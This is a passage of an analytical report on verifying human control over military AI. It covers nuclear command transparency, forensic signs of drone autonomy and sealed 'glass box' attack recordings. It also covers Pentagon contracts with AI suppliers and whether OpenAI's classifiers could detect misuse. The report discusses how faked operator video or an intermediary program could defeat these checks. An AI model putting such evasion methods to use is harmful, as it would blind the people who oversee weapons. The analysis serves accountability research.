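*Agreed definitions*, which states still lack, would only help outsiders judge whether something they had learned in another way was a breach. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss human control one function at a time, and that a UN study could collect governments' views. Another SIPRI paper suggests setting red lines for how much AI, and what kind, nuclear systems may contain. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons distrust such efforts because rules for human control might seem to legitimize a human decision to use the weapons.

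*Published doctrine*, which the UN General Assembly requested in resolution 80/23, would reveal only what a government chose to state. In 2003, for example, India announced that only a political council could authorize nuclear use and that an executive council would give it the information for its decisions. Readers of that announcement learn who decides, but not what software the executive council relies on.

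*Expert exchanges* would let officials ask follow-up questions. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests voluntary exchanges on each country's principles for human control, and a common agenda for the five recognized nuclear powers that would cover AI-generated assessments in warning systems. A rival's experts might learn a lot from noticing when officials hesitate, but the public would hear only what the participants chose to repeat. The UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters (2026) has begun a broader two-year study of transparency and confidence-building. The study is not specific to nuclear command, and it was still at an early stage in August 2026.

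*Fail-safe reviews*, in which a government examines its own safeguards, may do the most for safety. The European Leadership Network (2026) recommended them in February, noting that they need no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". In a July commentary, it called on states to repeat them as the technology changes and to test whether humans can still interrupt automated processes. Governments can accept such reviews easily because nobody else has to see the results, but unless a government published its findings, outsiders would learn only that a review had taken place.

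*Regular reports on AI tools* would reveal more about the early stages than any of these. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes that nuclear-armed states report to a standing group of experts on the AI they use in nuclear command and on their safeguards. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* describes a workshop that also suggested more openness about which functions use AI. Governments have a serious reason to refuse, since a rival who knew which program sorted the sensor data would know what to deceive. They could reduce that risk by naming functions but not programs, for example by reporting only that AI ranks infrared detections. The experts would still have to take the reports on trust.

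*Firebreaks* are barriers that prevent AI from starting a launch. Kimball wants states to keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and the Pugwash workshop added technical interlocks and restrictions on silent software updates. A physical gap is unusually easy to check, because inspectors can trace cables without reading code. This partly answers Lin's objection that inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing. Inspectors could confirm that the AI can't launch anything by itself, but an officer could still relay its output by telephone. Kimball would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, and inspectors would have to read code to check compliance with that rule.

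*Independent audits*, which Kimball (2026) added in September in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, could reveal the most. Washington, Moscow and Beijing are very unlikely to admit foreign auditors to a warning centre, but American inspectors already have much of the access they would need. An inspector general could publish a single unclassified finding on whether human analysts still examine the raw data before anyone calls the president. The public would learn more about human control from that finding than from any pledge so far. A rival would have reason to doubt it, since the inspector works for the government it inspects. It would be somewhat more believable if members of both parties in Congress had read the classified version and none disputed it.

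## Armed drones: what behaviour, wreckage and recordings can show

Outsiders see much more of a drone attack than of a nuclear command system. The drone flies over people who want to film it or shoot it down, and it often crashes where the enemy can pick it up. Ukrainian specialists have opened enough Russian drones to notice when the makers leave out a part. But the camera, motors and warhead can look the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

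### One airframe, two ways to attack

An operator flies an ordinary attack drone by watching its video and sending commands over a radio link. To choose its own target, the drone needs a program that searches the same video for shapes it was trained to recognize and steers towards a match. This may require a faster onboard computer, but Gubrud and Altmann note that once a drone has one, making it autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

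Some drones can operate either under human control or autonomously. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with rotors, circles over an area and then dives onto its target. It has a manual and an autonomous mode, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). Early versions of the V2U, a Russian drone with AI on board, also let an operator take over through a SIM card for a Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

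Many drones fall in between. One is the Molniya, a cheap Russian model made largely of foam and plywood. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the operator locks onto a target in the video, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming cuts the link. Because a human chose the target, this would satisfy a promise like Admiral Cooper's. But the software only follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it. If it lost a truck behind smoke and picked up a car on the other side, the drone would be attacking a target no human had chosen.

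### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation that a drone chose human targets comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo. In spring 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", which is made by a Turkish state-owned company. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

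This wording is weaker than it seems. The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone made any given attack, and "remotely engaged" suggests an operator. The sentence about programming could describe the weapon's abilities, which would be the same even if someone was flying the Kargu-2 by hand. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* points out that the Panel did not establish whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone or which mode it was in.

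The published evidence is thin. The Panel cited no source for the sentence about autonomy. For the Kargu-2 itself, it referred readers to a one-page graphic, and a table gives 27 May 2020 as the date when it identified the drone's transfer to Libya, for which it held Turkey responsible. The Panel was much more thorough in showing that a cargo ship called the *Bana* had carried weapons to Tripoli. It obtained tracking data with a gap of more than two days, a receipt for fuel delivered in the port and the testimony of three crew members. The difference is probably because the Panel was inspecting an arms embargo, so it had to prove that weapons had arrived, and it hardly mattered who or what aimed them afterwards.

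The Turkish denials don't quite agree with each other. STM's chief executive said that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, conceded that "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field". But he said, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, that Turkey never attacks a target it has not identified with complete certainty, and that humans control even the flight to the target. Anonymous Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown themselves to the target area in Libya, but that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

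The contradiction concerns navigation, so it may only reflect careless talk. More importantly, Demir vouched for the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, but the Panel's account does not make clear who operated the drones. A Libyan unit might not have followed Turkish rules.

Whoever operated the drones presumably had some video or data that could have settled the matter quickly. Four years after the Panel's report, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) could still only report the allegation and the denial.

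### Signs in the air

Kallenborn, who studies drones and weapons of mass destruction at King's College London, lists signs of autonomy that investigators could look for after an attack. Most of these signs show that software did something, but not whether it chose the target.

**Reaction speed.** If a drone dives a fraction of a second after a vehicle comes into view, a human probably didn't send the command, because the radio link and human reaction both take time. But an outside observer seldom knows when the operator first saw the vehicle. The operator may have followed it for ten minutes, waiting for it to reach open ground. Some very fast reactions would also be legal under the ban that Altmann proposes, which exempts close-in defences such as the American Phalanx gun. A slow reaction doesn't prove that a human decided, because a programmer could disguise an autonomous drone by adding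 a five-second pause, though this would lose some of the speed that makes such weapons attractive.

Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that each drone has its own operator when hundreds attack together, but this depends on how many operators an army has. CSIS reports roughly 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025, or about 73 a day along the entire front, which a few hundred pilots could manage by hand. Even in a true mass attack, the drones could be following routes programmed in advance, which Kallenborn notes is of little concern to arms controllers. Altmann suggests a more specific sign, a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could steer.

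A group of drones that adapts is more revealing. If air defences shoot down one drone and the rest scatter and regroup, they aren't just following a fixed route. But they may be running a program for keeping formation and avoiding fire, and a human could still have picked the target before take-off.

**Attacks that continue under jamming** show that radio commands were not steering the drone at the end of its flight. They are poor evidence of whether a human chose the target. The Molniya routinely carries out such attacks on targets that a human has locked, and other drones trail an optical fibre that lets the operator steer them to the target without radio.

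Footage can also be evidence against autonomy. The maker of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, says the drone has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and a Lancet operator has described an AI feature that takes over during the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who discussed one such strike with CSIS thought the manoeuvres in the video looked more like a person's. Drone makers want to sell drones, so outsiders should be about as suspicious of boasts about autonomy as of denials.

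### Signs on the ground

According to Kallenborn, investigators may recover logs, altitude data, images and video from a downed drone. A log of incoming commands would come close to showing whether a human decided to attack, because it would record any command sent before the dive. It would not show who sent the command or how carefully they had looked at the target. If the log is empty, the investigator needs to know whether that drone model records commands at all. Military drones may also encrypt their memory or destroy themselves. The enemy usually finds the wreck, and could alter a log or remove a part before anyone neutral sees it.

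**AI chips.** Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialized chip strong evidence that a drone could not act autonomously. Ukrainian specialists applied similar reasoning to the Orion, a large Russian drone whose manufacturer had advertised AI features. They found none of the advanced computing hardware that onboard AI usually needs, and CSIS concluded that the Orion is in practice a conventionally piloted aircraft. This reasoning works for drones that recognize objects in video but is weaker for cruder weapons, because a munition that homes in on radar signals can pick its target without an AI chip.

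As Kallenborn acknowledges, the presence of a chip does little to show whether a human chose the target. The chip could be there for navigation, or to hold a target that an operator has locked. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors also determine which parts of the weapon the chip controls. This would distinguish a chip that only cleans up the video from one that can release a bomb, provided the wiring survived the crash.

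**A missing receiver** is the strongest single sign on the list, because nobody can approve an attack in flight if the drone cannot receive the approval. The part may have burned, or a soldier may have taken it, but neither is likely for a whole series of similar wrecks. A better alternative explanation is that the drone flew to coordinates somebody chose before launch, as a cruise missile does. To rule this out, investigators need to find software that searches for targets, or see the drone attack something nobody could have known about at launch.

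The presence of a receiver proves much less than its absence, because an operator may never have used it. Wreckage can therefore rarely show that a human approved an attack, though it can show that no human could have done so.

### The V2U loses its modem

Ukrainian specialists have found a Russian drone, the V2U, that has target-searching software but no receiver. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the V2U's first known combat use to February 2025. By mid-May Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who had inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, which left plenty of wrecks to compare.

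According to CSIS, the V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, but those from October and November had no external communication system. The V2U carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial AI computer made by the American company Nvidia, which reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely used program for detecting objects in images. A laser altimeter helped the drone fly low without satellite navigation, and it compared camera images of the ground with stored photographs. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

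That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from two different periods. The incident that most strongly suggests a machine's choice took place in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly abandoned their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and then attacked. Observers would have needed the mission plan or a drone's memory to know that the group had abandoned its mission. V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the group. The drones that no operator could have redirected came months later, and their wrecks don't show what they attacked. Observers would also need to know whether those drones carried warheads, because Russia has a reconnaissance version that carries extra batteries instead.

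Experts disagree about how well such drones recognize objects. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine learning generally still needed an operator, for example to identify the target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that a V2U could learn to spot tanks and howitzers, but would struggle with the civilian vehicles that both armies use near the front. Poor recognition makes the weapon more dangerous to bystanders, but it doesn't mean that a human chooses the target.

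More recently, a Molniya hit a Ukrainian facility, and the wreck contained a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports Beskrestnov's statement that only the V2U had previously carried this equipment. No independent laboratory has publicly confirmed which chip the computer used. If Beskrestnov is right, the same foam airframe now flies both with and without an operator in control, and a person on the ground could not tell which version was coming.

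Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is fighting Russia and has an interest in alarming the countries whose chips end up in Russian drones. Still, its specialists had the physical parts, and they noticed the missing modem within months.

### A sealed record of every attack

Wreckage reaches investigators by luck. Gubrud and Altmann want evidence that a state creates on purpose, each time it attacks. Their scheme assumes a treaty that allows remotely operated weapons but requires an accountable human to command every attack, and an international organization to check compliance. It would work as follows:

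1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons. Each weapon and each control console carries a "glass box", a recording device whose design is public, and inspectors check the boxes regularly.
2. During an attack, the console records the operator's screen, hands and commands, from just before she selects the target until shortly after she orders the attack. The state keeps this recording.
3. The console's glass box computes a hash of the recording, the same kind of fingerprint that Mittelsteadt would take of a weapon's software, and stores it with the time of the command.
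4. The console sends the fingerprint to the weapon. The weapon's glass box stores it together with the time of firing and a fingerprint of the weapon's own data. The command must come before the shot, and the stored fingerprint shows that weapon and console were in contact.
5. Inspectors collect the fingerprints on their visits, or over a secure line.
6. Months later, the organization asks for some of the recordings, either at random or because somebody has challenged a particular attack. It computes each fingerprint again and compares it with the one it already holds.

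A typical fingerprint, or hash, has 256 bits and so about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so searching for an altered recording with the same fingerprint is hopeless. Altmann proposes that weapons that destroy themselves in the attack send their data to the control station just beforehand, and that the station compute both fingerprints.

A match proves that nobody changed the recording after the glass box sealed it, but not that the recording was genuine. A soldier could press buttons at a console while software on the drone chose the targets, or the state could feed the console prepared video. The two boxes make this harder because the fake must be ready by the time the weapon fires and must agree with the weapon's own data. Staging every attack with real soldiers would also take nearly as many people as having them decide. Generated video of an operator's hands would remove the need for those soldiers,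 and it is much easier to produce now than when Gubrud and Altmann published their idea in 2013. Altmann accepts that cheating, and ways to counter it, still need systematic study.

A state could also put recorders on the weapons it declares and keep others hidden. Recorders can't reveal an attack by a weapon that has none, so somebody has to notice the attack and ask about it. Wreckage is more useful here because it lets people question the state without having to prove anything about the drone's software. If villagers report the time of a strike and hand over the remains of a drone, the state must produce a recording that matches a stored fingerprint, admit that it has none or deny that the drone was its own.

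The scheme suits large, expensive drones better than the cheap ones now in wide use. Kallenborn writes that Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million drones. Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, but that may not hold for drones like the first Molniyas, which reportedly cost around $300 each. Jamming is also a problem because a Molniya that loses its link can't send back its last data. An operator who had properly locked the target would then have an incomplete record, much like one who had cheated.

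The design handles secrecy better than it handles other objections. Nobody can reconstruct a recording from its fingerprint, and the state hands over recordings only after they have lost their military value. An enemy who stole the database could still learn something from a complete list of attack times, which are stored with the fingerprints, so Gubrud and Altmann are slightly too confident when they write that it would contain only gibberish. The recordings themselves are a greater obstacle. If one showed an officer making her own decision and killing a family by mistake, her government might prefer to report the file lost, and inspectors would have trouble telling whether it was hiding the mistake or a breach of the treaty.

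Recordings are least useful for detecting an operator who approves everything. Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard, under which the commander must hold fire unless able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Recordings would expose some violations, such as an operator who never opened the raw video or who approved forty targets at two-second intervals. Selecting recordings at random would reveal such habits better than a few challenges would. But if software at headquarters had proposed the target an hour earlier, the recording would start too late to show it. Recordings also wouldn't expose an operator who always approves the target but looks at the screen for a full minute first.

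### The case that nobody can verify such limits

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann quotes this to rebut it, but also notes that the commission wanted the United States to pursue technical means of verifying future agreements.

Altmann has little hope for checks before an attack, but he thinks checks afterwards can be adequately certain, and he bases his reply on those. He also suspects the motives of some people who raise the objection, because governments have at times called a treaty unverifiable to avoid arguing openly against arms control.

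Kallenborn reaches a similar position for a different reason. Arms control has traditionally monitored production, because nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need special materials and equipment. A simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. He therefore wants investigators to examine how weapons are used, combining forensics with intercepted orders, military doctrine and public statements. He thinks this might deter the worst uses of autonomous weapons, though it would not stop all of them.

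The commission's statement remains largely correct if "verifiable" means that agreed procedures exist and work. The glass boxes are still a proposal, and Altmann calls for research, development and testing. But a breach can come to light without agreed procedures, as the V2U's missing modem did. The Ukrainians had unusual advantages, including months of attacks and wrecks on ground they controlled. If a state saved its autonomous drones for the first night of a war, there would be no wrecks to examine beforehand. Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful weapons of this kind need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. The test flights may well be hard to hide, but a satellite would have difficulty telling an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one.

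Checks before use may be slightly more promising than Altmann thinks. Mittelsteadt suggests attaching a sensor to a weapon that an inspector has approved. The sensor would continuously monitor the faint radiation the weapon's computer gives off while running code, and unexpected changes could reveal that somebody had altered the software. It might therefore catch an owner who changed the program and then restored it between two hash readings. Mittelsteadt presents this as an idea for engineers to examine, and such a sensor would be hard to justify on a $300 drone.

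Altmann's case has also weakened over time. In 2024 he argued that a preventive ban was still possible because autonomous weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart perhaps from early models, so armed forces would not have to give up anything they depended on. If CSIS is right about the V2U, a ban would now require Russia to give up a weapon it depends on.

Altmann also proposes a smaller step that could begin without a treaty. Armed forces would lodge fingerprints of their recordings with a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording was genuine. The United States could start supporting Cooper's promise this way now, at least for the attacks it chose to record.

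### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A week-long conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the conference did not agree to this. It also left open whether any accord would be binding. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

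It is unclear whether any of the drafts under discussion provides for checking compliance. The Associated Press account of the outcome mentions no inspections, recordings or other means of doing so.

The drafts' definition of a lethal autonomous weapon will affect what inspectors could check. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the group of government experts that prepared the conference, describes such a weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On a natural reading, a Kargu-2 with both modes would count even while an operator was flying it. To enforce a ban on such weapons, inspectors would have to establish what a drone's software could do, which Altmann thinks is virtually impossible. If the rule instead required a human command for each attack, inspectors could ask for a recording.

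Turkey does not want to be bound by either rule. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment in the experts' final report set no new legal standard and should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control". The delegate also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. This is compatible with Turkey's assurance that an operator always decides when a Kargu-2 strikes, because a government can follow a practice without accepting a duty to do so. But unless Turkey accepts such a duty, nobody will have the right to demand its recording of a disputed attack.

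## Targeting software: what suppliers and the public can see

Recovered drones and sealed recorders help investigators because the target is chosen in the weapon or at the console that controls it. When software in a headquarters proposes the target, the choice may be made a thousand miles away, and the missile carries little more than coordinates.

### From a database entry to a crater

The best-known American system of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Such platforms combine satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and old intelligence files. Image-recognition programs mark vehicles and buildings. A language model can search the files, summarize what they contain about a site and draft the case for attacking it. The platform can then rank the proposed targets and match each to an available weapon. Officers review the proposals before a commander approves them. During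 the Iran campaign, Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), by Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets.

If a cruise missile destroys a warehouse, fragments may identify the missile and the country that fired it. They don't show whether an analyst found the warehouse or software put it at the top of a list of 300, or whether the approving officer looked at anything besides the software's score. The log that would show this is on the attacker's classified computers, so the enemy can't collect it from the site as it can the fragments.

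Even the log may not show who or what chose a target. An analyst may have labelled a building a depot in 2015, a program may have moved it up the target list last night, and a colonel may have approved it this morning in a batch of forty. All three steps contributed, and the analyst and the colonel could each plausibly say that the real decision was made at another stage.

The models' suppliers have no authority over strikes, but they know the software better than almost any other outsider. In 2026, three of them accepted or demanded quite different terms for supplying the Pentagon.

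### Three sets of terms

On 28 February 2026 OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company lists three "red lines", one of which bars using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording it quotes is narrower. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but it "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The same limit applies to other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a human to approve.

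The clause forbids nothing unless another rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, according to officials who updated it. A future secretary could also relax the policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. But the published sentence on human control has no date, and only the requirement to test autonomous systems cites a dated version of the directive. Tillipman points out that the public can't assess OpenAI's claim without the full agreement.

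According to press accounts, Google agreed to a contract under which its model "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without human oversight, which is weaker than OpenAI's "will not". A person who only watches a screen and can intervene might count as "oversight". The contract reportedly gives Google no veto over what the military does. Google employees who opposed the deal objected that the company can't see how the military uses a model on isolated networks. If they are right, Google would not learn of a breach under either wording.

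Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions on two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms for military customers had always contained these prohibitions. Anthropic had the firmest limits of the suppliers but almost no way to see whether the military kept to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that the limits were purely contractual, that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

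| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic, before its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without human oversight | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| What the company can see | Queries that reach its cloud, by its own account | Nothing on isolated networks, according to objecting staff | No prompts and no risk scores |
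| What it can do about a breach | Block queries or end the contract | No veto | Object or end the contract, if it finds out |

### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. According to an undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems.

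In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in law, and that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He accused the company of claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and of growing hostile in the press. He complained that its leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations.

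The complaints about an approval role and about the question both concern contact that might let a supplier learn what the military was doing. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits if the department called for authorization in real time. Anthropic would have learned from such calls about the exceptions the department requested, but not about any it did not disclose.

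An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, media reports in the record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software "stop working". His reaction gives other suppliers a reason not to ask contractors about operations, even though a supplier that cannot see prompts has few other ways to learn about them.

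Courts have split over the label, partly because the Pentagon applied it under two different laws. On 27 August the California court held the first designation unlawful. The law behind that designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It also found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the government had backed away from its claim about a back door.

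On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. It read the broader 2018 law behind that designation as covering "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. This is consistent with the California court's finding about deployed models, because a company that can't alter a deployed model can still determine how later versions behave.

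Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

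The military has stopped using Anthropic's AI, whatever the judges decide. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the plan in September. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a BBC report in Spanish, confirmed in October that the department had stopped using Claude and had to move to other models. Palantir's technology chief said the same month that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

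### Could OpenAI tell if its limits were broken?

OpenAI makes a much stronger claim than the other two. It says it can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", because its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own classifiers, and its security-cleared staff are "in the loop".

**Cloud-only deployment.** OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't cover. This is a good argument about drones that have to work under jamming, but a poor one about targeting software at a headquarters, which runs in a data centre anyway. A cloud model could pick a building, and another program could send the coordinates to a cruise missile that has no language model on board.

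A classifier is a program that labels a model's inputs and outputs, for example as a request for help with targeting. Suppose an officer's software sends the query "Rank these twelve sites by military value and give reasons", and the model returns a ranking. The classifier can label this as targeting. But it can't detect whether three analysts then spend the afternoon checking the first site or a script forwards it to a launch crew, because the query is the same in both cases.

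Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that for 2% of such rankings a strike follows without any human weighing it. If the query reads the same whether or not a human is involved, the chance of a breach is still 2% after the classifier has processed it. OpenAI could learn more from many queries. If nine in ten fully automated systems sent requests at regular intervals through the night, but only three in ten supervised ones did, seeing that pattern would raise the chance to about 6%. That is a reason to ask questions, but it is far from verification, since an army may quite properly run its software overnight and have people review the results in the morning.

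A classifier would have more evidence to work with if the model acted as an agent with direct access to other software. A command from the model to a weapons system would be strong evidence of delegation. But a government that wanted to hide this could easily have another program send the command.

A classifier can also block a query, which requires much less knowledge. OpenAI could refuse every request to rank targets and be fairly sure that its models rarely ranked any. But that limit would be much broader than the one in the contract, and would also stop lawful, carefully supervised work.

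**Another company's platform.** A model's developer can see less if the model's output passes through a system like Maven. The platform might ask one model to translate an intercepted call and another to compare two satellite photographs, then combine the answers with its own score. The first model's developer would see a translation, but only the platform's operator and the military could see that it had helped to select a building. Tillipman notes that the developer's own contract with the Pentagon may not fully govern such use, because a separate commercial agreement with the platform company may set the terms. OpenAI has not specified what kind of contract it signed.

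Cleared staff could fill some of these gaps. An engineer who works beside the officers, for example, might notice that nobody opens the images any more. OpenAI describes engineers who help the government and safety researchers who help improve the systems, but it doesn't mention any right to attend targeting meetings or inspect strike records. These employees are also "in the loop" in a different sense from the one used in pledges, because they do not approve attacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

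OpenAI's claim is therefore believable for some breaches, such as an attempt to run its model on a drone or connect it openly to a weapon, but not for the more likely case in which people keep approving the software's proposals but stop examining them. OpenAI's quoted terms don't clearly forbid that, and its classifiers could not detect it.

The public cannot check what OpenAI reports either. "Independently" means that the company does not have to rely on the Pentagon's word. Its announcement mentions no outside auditor and no plan to publish how often the classifiers flag or block a request. The company also has a commercial reason to report no problems. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he runs a competitor and had no access to the system either. The Pentagon could test the classifiers, but they are supposed to monitor the Pentagon's own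 use of the system.

### Technical controls and the Pentagon's reply

Tillipman argues that enforcement depends less on a contract's terms than on the technical controls a supplier can maintain after deployment. A contractor who discovers a breach normally has to keep working and seek compensation later. Many AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard procurement rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It can end the contract, as OpenAI says it could, but only after the strike has happened. In wartime, the government may not let the supplier withdraw at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

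OpenAI's technical controls can block a query before the model answers it, so Tillipman thinks they may be the most meaningful protection available. But she asks whether the controls or the contract would prevail if they blocked a use the contract permits as lawful. The Pentagon would probably say the contract, since Hegseth told the department in a January memo to use models without "usage policy constraints" that might get in the way of lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman seems to know his position is fragile, since he told staff he hoped the models would be good enough for the government to put up with the safeguards "even if our safety stack annoys them".

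The D.C. Circuit's ruling may have weakened that protection further. The majority held that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A classifier that blocks lawful requests also prevents the military from using a function, so a future secretary could try the same argument against OpenAI. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

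The Pentagon has a serious argument. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, says more calmly that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Few people would want a software executive to decide, during a battle, which lawful attacks may go ahead. Voters can't remove the executive, who may know very little about the battle.

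This is a reason not to let suppliers stop an operation, but the Pentagon could still let someone see how the military uses the software. The government version of Claude already recorded risk scores that could not affect the model's behaviour. An inspector general with the right clearance could compare a sample of such scores with the strike records, without being able to delay an attack. The Pentagon's stated objections to Anthropic don't apply to its own inspector. A supplier would be a worse choice for this job, because it has no access to the strike records and the prompts may reveal operations.

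### How the public has found out

The public has learned about targeting software mostly from insiders who spoke without authorization and from lawsuits. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The Israeli military disputed the account and described Lavender as a database that analysts used to cross-check other intelligence. The 20-second figure came from people who had done the work. Outsiders could not check it against a log, and craters or satellite photographs could not have revealed it.

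In the American case, reporters revealed that Claude was proposing targets in Maven, but the best evidence of what Anthropic could see came from the litigation. The Pentagon had to file its internal memo, and Anthropic had to explain the conditions under which its model ran. Without the dispute, the public would probably not know that the government version of Claude recorded risk scores, or that Anthropic couldn't read them. Suppliers on good terms with the Pentagon leave no such court record, so much less is known about OpenAI's and Google's arrangements.

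Official inquiries can go further because investigators can demand the logs, but the government decides whether anyone else reads the result.

### The school in Minab

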